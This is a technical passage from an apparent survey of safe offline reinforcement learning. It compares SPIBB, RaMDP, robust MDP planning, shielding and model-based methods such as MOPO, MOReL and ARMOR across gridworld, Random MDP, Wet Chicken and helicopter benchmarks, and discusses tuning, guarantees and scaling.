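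The benchmark included Basic RL, the robust plan, RaMDP and high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which relies on importance sampling. HCPI sets some of the data aside, mixes a learned policy with the baseline in eleven proportions, and returns the mixture with the highest lower confidence bound on the held-out data.

RaMDP and $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB had the best average performance, with $\Pi_b$-SPIBB close behind. Basic RL improved on the baseline on average but remained far from optimal. HCPI was more cautious than Basic RL on small datasets and slightly better on large ones. The robust plan did worse than Basic RL.

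The algorithms ranked differently in the worst 1% of runs. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB stayed above the baseline at every dataset size, $\Pi_b$-SPIBB was a little behind it, and HCPI was nearly safe. RaMDP fell below the baseline on small datasets, despite its excellent average. The robust plan scored too low to fit on the chart. With a threshold of 20, both versions of SPIBB were safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

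### How one record misleads the planner

Suppose the data contain a single record of "left" in some cell, and the agent slipped to the right that time. In the estimated model, "left" then always moves the agent right. The action "right" does so only 75% of the time, so Basic RL picks "left" whenever it wants to go right. In the real grid, the agent goes the wrong way three times out of four, and when it returns to the cell, it picks "left" again.

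Such records are common. If 20 of the grid's 100 state-action pairs have one record each, the chance that at least one of those records shows a move in the opposite direction is 64%.

This probably also explains the odd result that Basic RL's average did not rise steadily with the amount of data. An action with no record gets the lowest possible value, so the planner avoids it. As the dataset grows, the action gets one or two records, and the planner can choose it long before its estimate is accurate. If the baseline takes an action 1% of the time, 100 visits to the state produce about one record of it.

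RaMDP with $\kappa=0.003$ offers little protection against an error of this size. In this grid, values change by roughly 0.05 per cell, so the false certainty about "left" raises its estimated value by about 0.014 over "right", while the penalty for a single record is only 0.003. In small datasets, the penalties also differ little between actions, because the alternatives have few records too. The penalty can still reverse a choice where a rare action looks only marginally better, and such cases may be frequent enough to account for the good average. It does not correct the large errors, which produce the disastrous runs.

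SPIBB avoids this error, because "left" cannot exceed its baseline probability until it reaches the count threshold.

### Why the robust plan stayed in the centre

The robust plan kept the agent near the centre of the grid, where there are the most records, instead of guiding it toward the goal. Laroche and colleagues explain that the outcome in the centre is well known (a reward of 0), while some states near the goal have poorly known transitions.

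In other words, the plan prefers a certain return of 0 to an uncertain positive return. But this preference cannot fully explain the choice. If the rewards were known, no policy could earn less than 0 in any model, so heading for the goal would have a guarantee at least as good as staying put.

The likely explanation is that their uncertainty set also lets each reward fall below its recorded average by up to $e(s,a)R_{max}$. In the worst model, every action's reward falls by this full amount, even if all its recorded rewards were 0. At $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.1$, an agent that forever repeats actions with 10,000 records each loses about 1.4 in this way. An agent that crosses three state-action pairs with 50 records each loses about 2.8, and reaching the goal adds at most 0.9. Counting only these reward errors, staying in the centre has the better guarantee.

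In the running example the robust plan has nowhere to hide, because every action ends the problem.

If this explanation is right, the failure comes from treating the rewards as unknown more than from robust planning in general. A designer who knows that only the goal gives a reward, or merely that no reward is negative, could restrict the uncertainty set accordingly and remove the incentive to stay put.

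### Data from a random policy

SPIBB's safety proof assumes that the baseline collected the data. To see how much this matters, Laroche and colleagues repeated the gridworld test with data from a uniformly random policy but kept the original baseline as SPIBB's fallback.

Both versions of SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods, apart from slight failures with low thresholds on the smallest datasets. Basic RL improved greatly. Its average performance now rose steadily with the amount of data, and it was safe from 100 trajectories on. Much of its trouble in the original test therefore came from lopsided data rather than too little data.

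RaMDP no longer did any better than Basic RL. This makes sense because a random policy takes each of the four actions equally often, so the penalties within a state nearly cancel. With 20 records of one action and 30 of another, the penalties differ by about 0.0001. It was harder for HCPI to improve on the baseline than before, and the robust plan was still outside the chart's range.

The two versions of SPIBB also changed places, with $\Pi_b$-SPIBB slightly ahead, because a random policy takes bad actions as often as good ones.

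### The quality of the baseline

The second benchmark, Random MDPs, generates a new environment for every run. Each state has four actions, and each action can lead to four next states. The only reward is 1 for reaching a final state, which the generator places where it is hardest to reach. The paper's main text gives 50 states, but its appendix gives 25. This affects comparisons of dataset sizes, because doubling the number of states halves the number of records per state-action pair.

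A parameter $\eta$ sets the quality of the baseline, from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an optimal one. The generator starts from a softened version of the optimal policy. It then repeatedly picks a random state and moves 0.1 of probability from the best action to another one, until the performance has dropped to the target. To make different environments comparable, the test divides the new policy's gain over the baseline by the gain that an optimal policy would achieve. The baseline therefore scores 0, the optimum scores 1, and a policy worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

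With a weak baseline ($\eta=0.1$), Basic RL and RaMDP did best on both the mean and the 1%-CVaR. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets because it kept copying the baseline's bad decisions, but it caught up on larger ones.

With a strong baseline ($\eta=0.9$), $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB had the best average performance, followed by RaMDP, $\Pi_b$-SPIBB and Basic RL, though all four were fairly close. In the worst 1% of runs, only the SPIBB algorithms stayed near or above the baseline. Across all baselines, RaMDP was unsafe whenever the baseline was strong or the dataset was small. $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB was safe everywhere except in the hardest case, where too low a threshold made it slightly unsafe.

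Laroche and colleagues remark that −0.5 is still a good performance. This is true at $\eta=0.9$, where the baseline is so close to the optimum that a score of −0.5 corresponds to a policy 85% of the way from random to optimal. At $\eta=0.1$, the same score would correspond to a policy worse than random. They also say that the theorem predicts a loss of this kind, but the theorem only allows for one, and at $N_\wedge=10$ it allows for a loss of any size.

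How the generator builds the baseline also favours $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, because a strong baseline made from the optimal policy gives little probability to bad actions. A baseline based on a long-used rule of thumb may give them more.

### Penalties against restrictions

Scholl and colleagues ran the most useful later comparison in 2022. It covered penalty methods (RaMDP, DUIPI and R-MIN), which change the policy evaluation step, and restriction methods (SPIBB and its relatives), which change the policy improvement step.

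They also describe robust planning as a restriction, which seems wrong to me as a description of the planning itself. Only the acceptance test restricts which policy can be returned. Without that test, a robust planner may return any policy and differs from Basic RL only in using lower values. This makes it a penalty method like RaMDP, though RaMDP is cruder.

Their study used 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks. The first was Random MDPs with 50 states and $\eta=0.9$. After building the baseline, they turned another state into a final state with a reward of 1, so that the baseline would not depend entirely on knowledge of the optimal policy.

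The second problem was Wet Chicken, the river with a waterfall. The river has strong turbulence and no current near one bank, and weak turbulence and a strong current near the other. The reward at each step is the boat's distance from the starting end, at most 4. The baseline policy steers for the middle of the river and paddles back hard once it is there, but takes a random action 10% of the time. It earns 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a random policy and 43.1 for the optimal one.

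This baseline is easy to improve. In the middle cell, paddling at half power moves the boat one cell closer to the falls on average and cannot send it over in that step. But the baseline tries each alternative only 2% of the time, so it takes roughly 350 visits to a state to record a given alternative seven times.

On Random MDPs, RaMDP and DUIPI had the highest averages from 20 trajectories on. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which constrains only increases in an action's probability, came next with Basic RL, and the two original SPIBB algorithms came last. For small datasets, the order was nearly the reverse in the worst 1% of runs. The whole SPIBB family did very well, since it returns a policy close to the baseline when there is little data. RaMDP and R-MIN did very poorly, and Basic RL was the worst overall. DUIPI was poor below 100 trajectories and the best above that.

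On Wet Chicken, RaMDP again had the highest average, followed by the SPIBB family. Basic RL and DUIPI had the lowest averages, and R-MIN did extremely badly with little data. In the worst 1%, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB came first, followed by the other two Soft-SPIBB algorithms, and Basic RL was again too low to appear on the chart.

Scholl and colleagues conclude that penalties give higher average performance and restrictions give greater reliability, especially when data are scarce. A plausible explanation is that a penalty method can switch entirely to a promising action with few records, which usually improves performance but sometimes fails badly. A restriction limits the damage but gives up part of the gain.

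This rule about the two classes has clear exceptions, though. DUIPI is a penalty method, yet it was the most reliable on Random MDPs with enough data and had some of the worst average results on Wet Chicken. In the 2019 tests, $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB matched or beat RaMDP on average in the gridworld and with strong baselines. The change by 2022 may be due to the extra final state, which leaves more to gain by departing from the baseline, and to RaMDP's much larger penalty weight.

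### What the tuned settings show

Scholl and colleagues searched for the best setting of each method on each benchmark:

| Method | Random MDPs | Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | κ = 0.05 | κ = 2 |
| DUIPI | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.5 |
| R-MIN | threshold 3 | threshold 3 |
| Both SPIBB versions | N∧ = 10 | N∧ = 7 |
| Approx- and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |

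The best $\kappa$ differs by a factor of 40 between the benchmarks, and the best $N_\wedge$ by a factor of 1.4. Most of the difference in $\kappa$ comes from the scale of the returns. An optimal policy earns about 0.6 on Random MDPs and 43.1 on Wet Chicken, so the best $\kappa$ is about 8% of the optimal return on Random MDPs and 5% on Wet Chicken.

This doesn't give a rule for setting $\kappa$. The best value in the gridworld was 0.003, or 0.5% of the optimal return.

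None of these settings provides a useful guarantee. If DUIPI's errors were normal, $\xi=0.1$ would give a lower bound that holds 54% of the time. For Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB on Wet Chicken, $\epsilon=1$ allows a loss of 800, although no return exceeds 80, and the tuned confidence parameter $\delta=1$ gives no confidence that even this bound holds. The experiments therefore test all the algorithms, even those with proofs, as heuristics.

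The search also used true performance in the simulator, which helped most where results are sensitive to the parameter. Setting $N_\wedge$ too high reduces improvement somewhat, and setting it somewhat too low reduces safety a little, whereas RaMDP's $\kappa$ had a very narrow useful range in the gridworld. The published curves for RaMDP therefore probably show better performance than a user would get in practice.

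The 2019 comparison by Laroche and colleagues put RaMDP at a disadvantage by reporting its results at $\kappa=0.003$ on Random MDPs as well as in the gridworld. Scholl and colleagues found that a value 17 times as large worked best on their version of Random MDPs. Even with that larger value, RaMDP did badly in the worst 1% of runs with few trajectories, so poor tuning does not fully explain its unreliability.

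### Was robust planning tested fairly?

I don't think these experiments settle much about robust MDPs, for several reasons.

Laroche and colleagues say they ran the robust plan and RaMDP in their benchmark without the acceptance tests, which always failed. In the 25-state gridworld, the robust plan failed its test on every dataset under 50,000 trajectories, or about a million transitions. The off-the-chart results therefore come from a planner without its safety mechanism. With the tests, both methods would have scored exactly 0.4 on both measures, making them perfectly safe but useless at these dataset sizes.

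The search over settings was also uneven. They varied the penalty for RaMDP by a factor of a million, but varied only $\delta$ for the robust plan, from 0.05 to 1. They found that $\delta$ made little difference, and it could hardly have made any, because the radius shrinks by only 6% over that range. The natural counterpart to tuning $\kappa$ would have been to replace the radius with $c/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ and tune $c$, although this would have lost the guarantee, as tuning $\kappa$ does.

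These comparisons also use only one kind of uncertainty set, the L1 ball with the distribution-free radius. It is close to the most pessimistic choice, and it did far worse than Bayesian sets in the experiments of Lobo and colleagues. None of the comparisons tests SPIBB against a robust plan with a Bayesian set, a set shaped to the values, or a set restricted to neighbouring cells.

Later work did not fill the gap either. Scholl and colleagues left out both robust MDPs and HCPI because of their inferior results in two earlier papers, the SPIBB paper and the Soft-SPIBB paper by Nadjahi and colleagues. Laroche and Tachet des Combes co-wrote both, so the case against robust planning comes from one research group.

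New methods in this family have tended to come out ahead in the papers that introduced them. SPIBB did so in 2019. Nadjahi and colleagues then reported that their Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB in both average performance and safety, and in 2022 the best member of the family was the new variant by Scholl and colleagues. This is normal in machine learning and does not make the results wrong. The finding that deserves the most confidence is that SPIBB and its relatives are more reliable than Basic RL and RaMDP when the baseline is good and data are scarce, because two groups obtained it with different settings.

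### Adding a robust shield to SPIBB

The most recent experiments combine the two families. Galesloot and colleagues use a robust model to rule out dangerous actions and SPIBB to choose among the rest. The user has to say which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate each transition probability from the data and put an interval around it, so that all the intervals hold together with probability at least 90%.
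2. For each action, compute the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards.
3. Remove every action for which this probability is not above $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the accepted risk.
4. Remove the same actions from the baseline, and share their probability equally among the actions that remain in that state.
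5. Run SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

Shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and DUIPI were tested on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs each. The benchmarks were Random MDPs with five added traps, Wet Chicken, Frozen Lake (an 8×8 slippery lake with holes), and a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. With little data, the shielded versions generally performed better both on average and in their worst runs. With plenty of data, the results of the shielded and unshielded versions converged. The largest effect was in Pac-Man, where even the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

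In Frozen Lake, the shielded policies almost never had a negative return. On small datasets, they avoided the holes but also didn't reach the goal. The robust plan in the 2019 grid behaved similarly by staying in the centre, but in Frozen Lake the danger is real and avoiding it counts as a success.

The shield's guarantee covers only single actions. It assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and it ignores risks already taken. Suppose an action carries a 5% risk of immediate failure, and a perfectly safe alternative is always available later. With $\theta=0.2$ the shield allows this action every time, so a policy can take it ten times in a row and fail with probability 40%. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the problem tractable.

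If no action in some state meets the limit, the method allows the actions that come closest, so the guarantee does not hold in that state. SPIBB's own guarantee now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, so a user who wants to do no worse than the original baseline has to check that separately. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline got worse with more data, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the same fixed limit.

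The comparison is also uneven because the shield uses a map of the holes, which the unshielded algorithms don't have. In Frozen Lake, if each move has three possible next cells, ten records leave a margin of about ±0.7 around each probability, and with three records the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. With so little data, the shield relies almost entirely on the map to remove moves that could end in a hole. Some of the improvement on small datasets must therefore come from knowing where the holes are, and only some from the robust calculation.

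A fairer test would compare the shield with the version of SPIBB by Engelen and colleagues that removes useless actions before learning, and would give that version the same list of unsafe states.

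## Large and infinite state spaces

The methods so far store counts, probabilities or values for every state-action pair. That works on a grid of 25 cells, but a problem with only 20 yes-or-no variables already has about a million states, and a helicopter has infinitely many, because its position and velocity vary continuously.

### What breaks

As the state space grows, state-action counts are the first thing to stop being useful. In a continuous space, the same state practically never occurs twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. SPIBB with a threshold of 2 or more then returns the baseline, and RaMDP subtracts the same penalty from every recorded pair. Counts are little more useful in large finite spaces. With 20 binary state variables and four actions, 100,000 records cover at most 2.4% of the state-action pairs.

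The L1 radius also grows with the square root of the number of states. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.1$, the logarithm in its formula is 704, and the ball excludes no distributions until a state-action pair has 352 observations. Collecting that many for all 4,000 pairs takes at least 1.4 million transitions. The bound is loose, but much of this growth reflects actual estimation error. If an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, an estimate from 352 observations typically lies at an L1 distance of about 1.4 from the true distribution, and the maximum possible distance is 2.

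Nadjahi and colleagues use a smaller radius for the value of following the baseline. It avoids this growth and, with 1,000 states, becomes informative at six observations, but it still requires a count for every state-action pair.

Robust planning requires further computation because the adversary searches all next states for the worst distribution. With a million states and four actions, sorting alone takes on the order of $10^{14}$ operations per sweep. For $s$-rectangular sets, *Scalable First-Order Methods for Robust MDPs* (2020) reports that the running time of the fastest earlier method grows as $|A||S|^3$ times logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of states makes it at least eight times slower.

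The usual remedy is function approximation, which computes values from a formula with relatively few adjustable weights, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. When it is combined with robust updates, the values may never converge. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and every step gives a reward of −1. With $\gamma=0.95$, both states have value −20 in every possible model. The approximation assigns $w$ to A and $2w$ to B, and after each sweep the planner picks the $w$ that best fits both updated values.

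In the estimated model, each state leads to A or B with equal probability. Ordinary updates give $w_{new}=0.855\,w-0.6$, which settles at about −4.1, a poor but stable fit. With a radius of 1, the adversary can send every move to B, which has the lower approximate value, and the update becomes $w_{new}=1.14\,w-0.6$. Starting from zero, $w$ reaches about −3,000 after 50 sweeps and keeps falling.

### Robust dynamic programming with features

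Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, found a condition that rules this out. They write the value of a state as $\phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ is a short list of features. To evaluate a policy, they repeatedly fit the weights to robust updates along a recorded trajectory:

$$w_{k+1}=\arg\min_w \sum_t\Big(\phi(s_t)^\top w-r_t-\gamma\min_{p\in\Xi(s_t,a_t)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\phi(s')^\top w_k\Big)^2.$$

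This converges if some $\beta<1$ satisfies $\gamma\,p(s')\le\beta\,\hat p(s')$ for every plausible distribution $p$ and every next state $s'$, where $\hat p$ is the distribution that produced the data. At $\gamma=0.95$, no plausible model may raise the probability of any transition more than about 5% above its value under $\hat p$. An L1 ball violates this condition whenever it includes a distribution that allows a transition with zero probability under $\hat p$. Even a ball without such distributions would need a radius below about 0.1. With 1,000 states, the standard formula gives a radius that small only after about 140,000 observations per state-action pair.

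The condition does not apply to transitions that end the problem, so the method suits decisions about when to stop. Tamar and colleagues tested it on pricing financial options, where the holder decides when to exercise. They also show that the iteration can diverge if the condition fails in a single state, even when the algorithm stores that state's value exactly. The iteration always converges when the approximation only averages stored values, because averaging cannot increase the largest error.

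The method replaces the table of values but takes the uncertainty set as given. *Learning Robust Options* (2018) describes the same evaluation step and notes that it is efficient when the set is convex in a few parameters. The user must still choose those parameters from the data.

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, do without an explicit model. Their robust version of Q-learning samples next states from a simulator and corrects each update for the worst disturbance of a fixed size. The learner doesn't know the simulator's probabilities, so it may allow disturbances that would make some of them negative. If these lie at most an L1 distance $\beta$ outside the legitimate set, the relative error of the learned values is at most

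$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.95$, a $\beta$ of 0.01 already allows an error of 23%, and the guarantee no longer holds once $\beta$ reaches about 0.053. For neural networks, Roy and colleagues prove convergence only to a local minimum of their loss. Because the user sets the size of the disturbance, the method protects more against a slightly wrong simulator than against scarce data.

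### Sets that use known structure

A system of ten computers, each working or broken, has 1,024 states. With four possible maintenance actions, a general model needs 4,096 distributions over those states. If each computer's next condition depends only on the action, its own condition and the conditions of two neighbours, the model has $10\times8\times4=320$ unknown probabilities instead, and every record provides an observation for all ten computers.

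A factored uncertainty set puts an interval around each of the 320 probabilities. Keeping each computer's error below 0.05 is enough to keep the L1 error of the joint distribution below 0.5. By the standard formula with $\delta=0.1$, this takes about 224,000 evenly spread transitions, compared with about 24 million for ordinary L1 balls.

In return, the adversary's problem becomes harder, because the probability of each joint outcome is a product of ten numbers that the adversary chooses. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* turns such problems into linear programs. A similar approach uses sets with linear structure. It assumes that every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, and puts an uncertainty set around each unknown one.

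Both kinds of set keep the $1-\delta$ guarantee if the assumed structure is right. If a broken computer also affects a third neighbour, the set may exclude the true model no matter how much data the learner has.

### Training a model to be the adversary

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, replace the separate L1 balls with a limit on the average error over the dataset:

$$\Xi=\Big\{P:\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i),\,P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\big)^2\le\xi\Big\}.$$

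Here $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the L1 distance, and $n$ is the number of recorded transitions. If the adversary uses the whole allowance on one pair, the distance there can reach $\sqrt{\xi n/N(s,a)}$, which still scales as $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. But all pairs now share one allowance, and the constraint does not limit pairs without data.

In the running example with $\xi=0.005$, the best policy mixes 41% u, 54% m and 5% r, because a mix forces the adversary to divide the allowance. In the worst model, all three success rates fall to 0.57. The policy's true value is 0.617, slightly above the baseline's 0.607.

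The theory comes from a 2021 paper by Uehara and Sun. With high probability the set contains the true environment, so a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its true value. The policy with the best worst-case value is also nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The gap depends on how rich the family of candidate models is, rather than directly on the number of states.

Uehara and Sun gave no practical algorithm. RAMBO approximates one as follows:

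1. Train several neural networks to predict the next state and reward from the data.
2. Simulate short sequences of two or five steps, starting from recorded states.
3. Improve the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions.
4. Adjust the networks so that the policy's value falls while they still fit the data.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 minimises $\lambda V^\pi-\frac1n\sum_i\log P(s_i',r_i\mid s_i,a_i)$. Gradient steps on the first term make an outcome less likely if it is better than expected and more likely if it is worse. This is a gradual version of moving probability from the best next states to the worst. Away from the data, the second term does not counteract this effect, so the model becomes pessimistic there.

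RAMBO never checks whether the model stays inside the set. Rigter and colleagues fix $\lambda$ at 0.0003 or 0. Setting it to 0 removes the adversary, and this worked best on some datasets. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to the policies that RAMBO returns.

### Keeping a reference policy

ARMOR, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, does the same for robust baseline regret, the worst-case shortfall against a reference policy. Its uncertainty set contains every model whose prediction loss on the data is within $\alpha$ of the best model's loss. If the true environment is in the set, the exact solution is at least as good as the reference policy.

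Unlike in SPIBB, the reference need not be the policy that produced the data. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of five cells. The data contain only moves to the left, which earn 0.1, while the reference always goes right, where the reward is 1. Most pessimistic methods would go left. But going right is rewarded in some plausible models, and the agent can do at least as well as the reference in all of them only by copying it where there are no data.

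In the running example, a model in which all three actions succeed equally often fits the records only slightly worse than the recorded rates do. Any $\alpha$ above about 1.15 admits this model. No change to the baseline improves performance under this model, so ARMOR keeps the baseline. Covering the true rates with 90% confidence requires an $\alpha$ of about 3.1, which is well above that threshold.

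The guarantee holds for every $\alpha$ above a threshold, so a user can safely choose a larger value than necessary. The threshold is proportional to $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of candidate models. For a network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, the logarithm is about 2.2 million. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and there are a million transitions, the set includes models that assign each recorded outcome, on average, about a ninth of the probability that the best model does. For unrestricted tables, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an $\alpha$ proportional to $|S|^2|A|\log(1/\delta)$, which still grows with the number of states and actions.

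ARMOR's improvement also depends on the reference policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that ARMOR cannot improve on a reference policy that is optimal for at least one model in the set. Basic RL's policy is optimal for the estimated model, so a user who supplies it as the reference gets no improvement, even if that policy always plays r.

The practical version of ARMOR trains one network instead of several. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the trained adversary is too weak. They tested this version on 14 datasets, with a reference policy copied from expert data. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 and better on 5, but they counted overlapping confidence intervals as "no worse", which is a lenient test of safety.

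### Penalties from model ensembles

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, carry the reward-adjusted MDP over to neural networks. They plan in a learned model with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value, by the same argument as for the full RaMDP penalty.

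Yu and colleagues also propose a measure of error that is better suited to continuous states. If a deterministic model predicts a position 2 cm away from the true one, the L1 distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is 2, the same as if the model had predicted the other end of the room. If the value function changes by at most $L$ per centimetre, the 2 cm error changes the next state's value by at most $2L$. However, $L$ generally cannot be verified.

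No one has a valid $u$ for a neural network, so MOPO trains several networks that each predict an average outcome and a standard deviation, and uses the largest standard deviation in place of $u$. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) labels this quantity "max aleatory", meaning it measures randomness in the outcomes. An overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement between the networks, which reflects a lack of data.

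The difference changes which action is chosen in the running example. If the networks reproduce the recorded rates, the predicted standard deviations are 0.49 for u, 0.46 for m and 0.43 for r. Action r has the least data but gets the smallest penalty, so MOPO chooses it for every $\lambda$. Disagreement between networks trained on resampled data would be about 0.03 for u, 0.06 for m and 0.22 for r. With this penalty, MOPO would choose m for any $\lambda$ between about 0.3 and 4. The predicted standard deviation is probably a more reasonable penalty for simulated robots with nearly deterministic dynamics, where a large value usually means that the network has seen little relevant data.

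*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the total variation error of its predicted transitions is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives the lowest reward. This resembles R-MIN, with a test of the model in place of a count. In practice, MOReL measures how much the predictions of several networks differ.

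A policy's value in this pessimistic model can exceed its true value by at most $2\gamma R_{max}\,\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, apart from errors in the starting distribution. The bound for Basic RL has the same factor, so at $\gamma=0.95$ this bound is also informative only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.05. There can be a further loss if the optimal policy crosses the boundary. This loss can be about 24 times the largest reward if the policy crosses after 10 steps, but only 0.24 times if it crosses after 100.

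Kidambi and colleagues prove that MOReL approximately matches or improves on the policy that collected the data. The number of trajectories this takes grows with $1/d_{min}^2$, where $d_{min}$ is the share of visits that go to the rarest state-action pair. If that share is 0.1%, this factor is one million. In a continuous space $d_{min}$ has no useful meaning, so the result applies only to finite problems.

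The advantage of a soft penalty over HALT is that the agent can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. Later methods mostly change where the penalty is applied. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts uncertainty from the value targets, and compares its method, MOMBO, with MOPO and another MOPO successor, MOBILE. MOPO remains in use, but *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that it often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

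### SPIBB with a neural network

SPIBB adapts easily to deep Q-networks (DQN), a standard algorithm in which a neural network learns the action values $Q(s,a)$. For each recorded transition, training pulls the network's prediction toward a target. In SPIBB-DQN, by Laroche and colleagues, the target is

$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'\in B}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')+\gamma\Big(\sum_{a'\notin B}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\Big)\max_{a'\notin B}Q(s',a'),$$

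where $B$ contains the bootstrapped actions in the next state $s'$. Suppose the next state offers the three actions of the running example, with their recorded rates as values and only r bootstrapped. The future part of the target is $0.02\times0.75+0.98\times0.70=0.701$ before discounting. Ordinary DQN would use 0.75, the unreliable estimate for r. In a finite MDP with exact counts, these targets have a single solution, the same as that of tabular SPIBB.

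In a continuous space the algorithm needs pseudo-counts, which also give credit for similar states. Laroche and colleagues use

$$\tilde N(s,a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\max\big(0,\,1-d(s,s_i)\big),$$

where $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between states. Three records of the same action at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 add up to a pseudo-count of 1.5.

How much each record counts as evidence depends on the choice of distance. Eighty records at a distance of 0.9 give a pseudo-count of 8, even if no record is close to the state in question. Expressing velocity in different units changes the distances, so a threshold that had no units in the tabular case now depends on them. For camera images, the straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor guide to whether two situations call for the same action.

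An example by Delgrange and colleagues shows how harmful a bad notion of similarity can be. Two states look the same to the agent because they have nearly the same value under the current policy. A rarely used action earns 2 in the first state and loses 20 in the second. The second state occurs a tenth of the time, so always taking the action loses 0.2 on average, but records from the first state make it look good in both. Pseudo-counts that treat these states as close would cause SPIBB-DQN to make the same mistake, and the tabular safety proof doesn't cover this case.

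### The helicopter task

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter in a square room with sides of length 1. The helicopter starts in one corner region with a random velocity, and nine actions control its acceleration. The flight ends when the helicopter leaves the room or goes too fast. The reward is up to 10 for leaving near the opposite corner, and -1 for going too fast or leaving more than a third of a side away from that corner. The baseline is a partly trained DQN with added randomness.

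The experiments used 20 datasets of each size (10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 transitions) and trained 15 networks on each dataset, which gives 300 runs per threshold for each size. Ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average from a threshold of 1, and in the worst 10% of runs from a threshold of 8.

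This is good evidence that SPIBB can work beyond tabular problems, but it comes from a single small task. The worst 10% consists of 30 runs, which could come from as few as two datasets. Randomness in training also affects the results. On one dataset, DQNs that differed only in their random seed produced very different policies, while SPIBB-DQN was stable at thresholds of 4 and above.

A threshold of 8 is also less restrictive here than in the tabular setting. If 10,000 transitions were spread evenly over the states and actions, a typical state-action pair would have a pseudo-count of about 100. The threshold therefore restricts only actions that are rare across a large part of the room.

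RaMDP performed far worse than the baseline for all eight values of $\kappa$ between 0.001 and 0.1, with 75 runs each on datasets of 10,000 transitions. The values tried were probably too small. With a pseudo-count of 100, even $\kappa=0.1$ lowers the reward by only 0.01, in a task with rewards of up to 10. On the two benchmarks of Scholl and colleagues, the best $\kappa$ was 5% to 8% of the optimal return, which could be several times the largest value tried here. The experiment shows that RaMDP is hard to tune, but it could still work on this task.

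Laroche and colleagues also varied the noise in the helicopter's movements. With less noise, the baseline performed better and SPIBB-DQN improved on it less. SPIBB-DQN still improved on the baseline safely when there was more noise.

According to Simão and colleagues, the softer version of SPIBB by Nadjahi and colleagues did particularly well on a continuous navigation task. When they replaced the known baseline with one estimated from the data, the method still beat the competing algorithms by a large margin, especially on small datasets.

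Computing the pseudo-counts is slow because the algorithm compares every record with every other. The computation took about 20 minutes for 10,000 transitions. With quadratic growth, a million transitions would take more than four months, so larger problems need a different way of estimating counts.

### Factored, tree-search and online versions

Simão and colleagues mention earlier work by Simão and Spaan that adapts SPIBB to factored problems. In the example of the ten computers, 2,000 evenly spread records give each state-action pair less than half a record on average. But each action has about 62 records for every combination of states of a computer and its two neighbours. With a threshold of 10 records, ordinary SPIBB could hardly change the policy, while a version that counts records for these combinations could change it in every state. As with factored uncertainty sets, this is safe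 only if the assumed dependencies are right.

In 2023, Castellini and colleagues published a version of SPIBB that uses tree search to reduce the computation needed for planning. It simulates possible futures from the current state only, so it never has to sweep through all states. It applies SPIBB's restriction in each simulated state and approaches the SPIBB policy as the number of simulations grows. It still needs enough records of each state-action pair whose probability it changes.

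Deep SPI, by Delgrange and colleagues, gives up the fixed dataset. They argue that tabular methods do not scale because their error bounds must hold for all state-action pairs at once. Their algorithm learns a model and a compressed description of the states while the agent acts, and limits every policy change to

$$2-C\;\le\;\frac{\pi_{new}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{old}(a\mid s)}\;\le\;C,\qquad 1<C<2.$$

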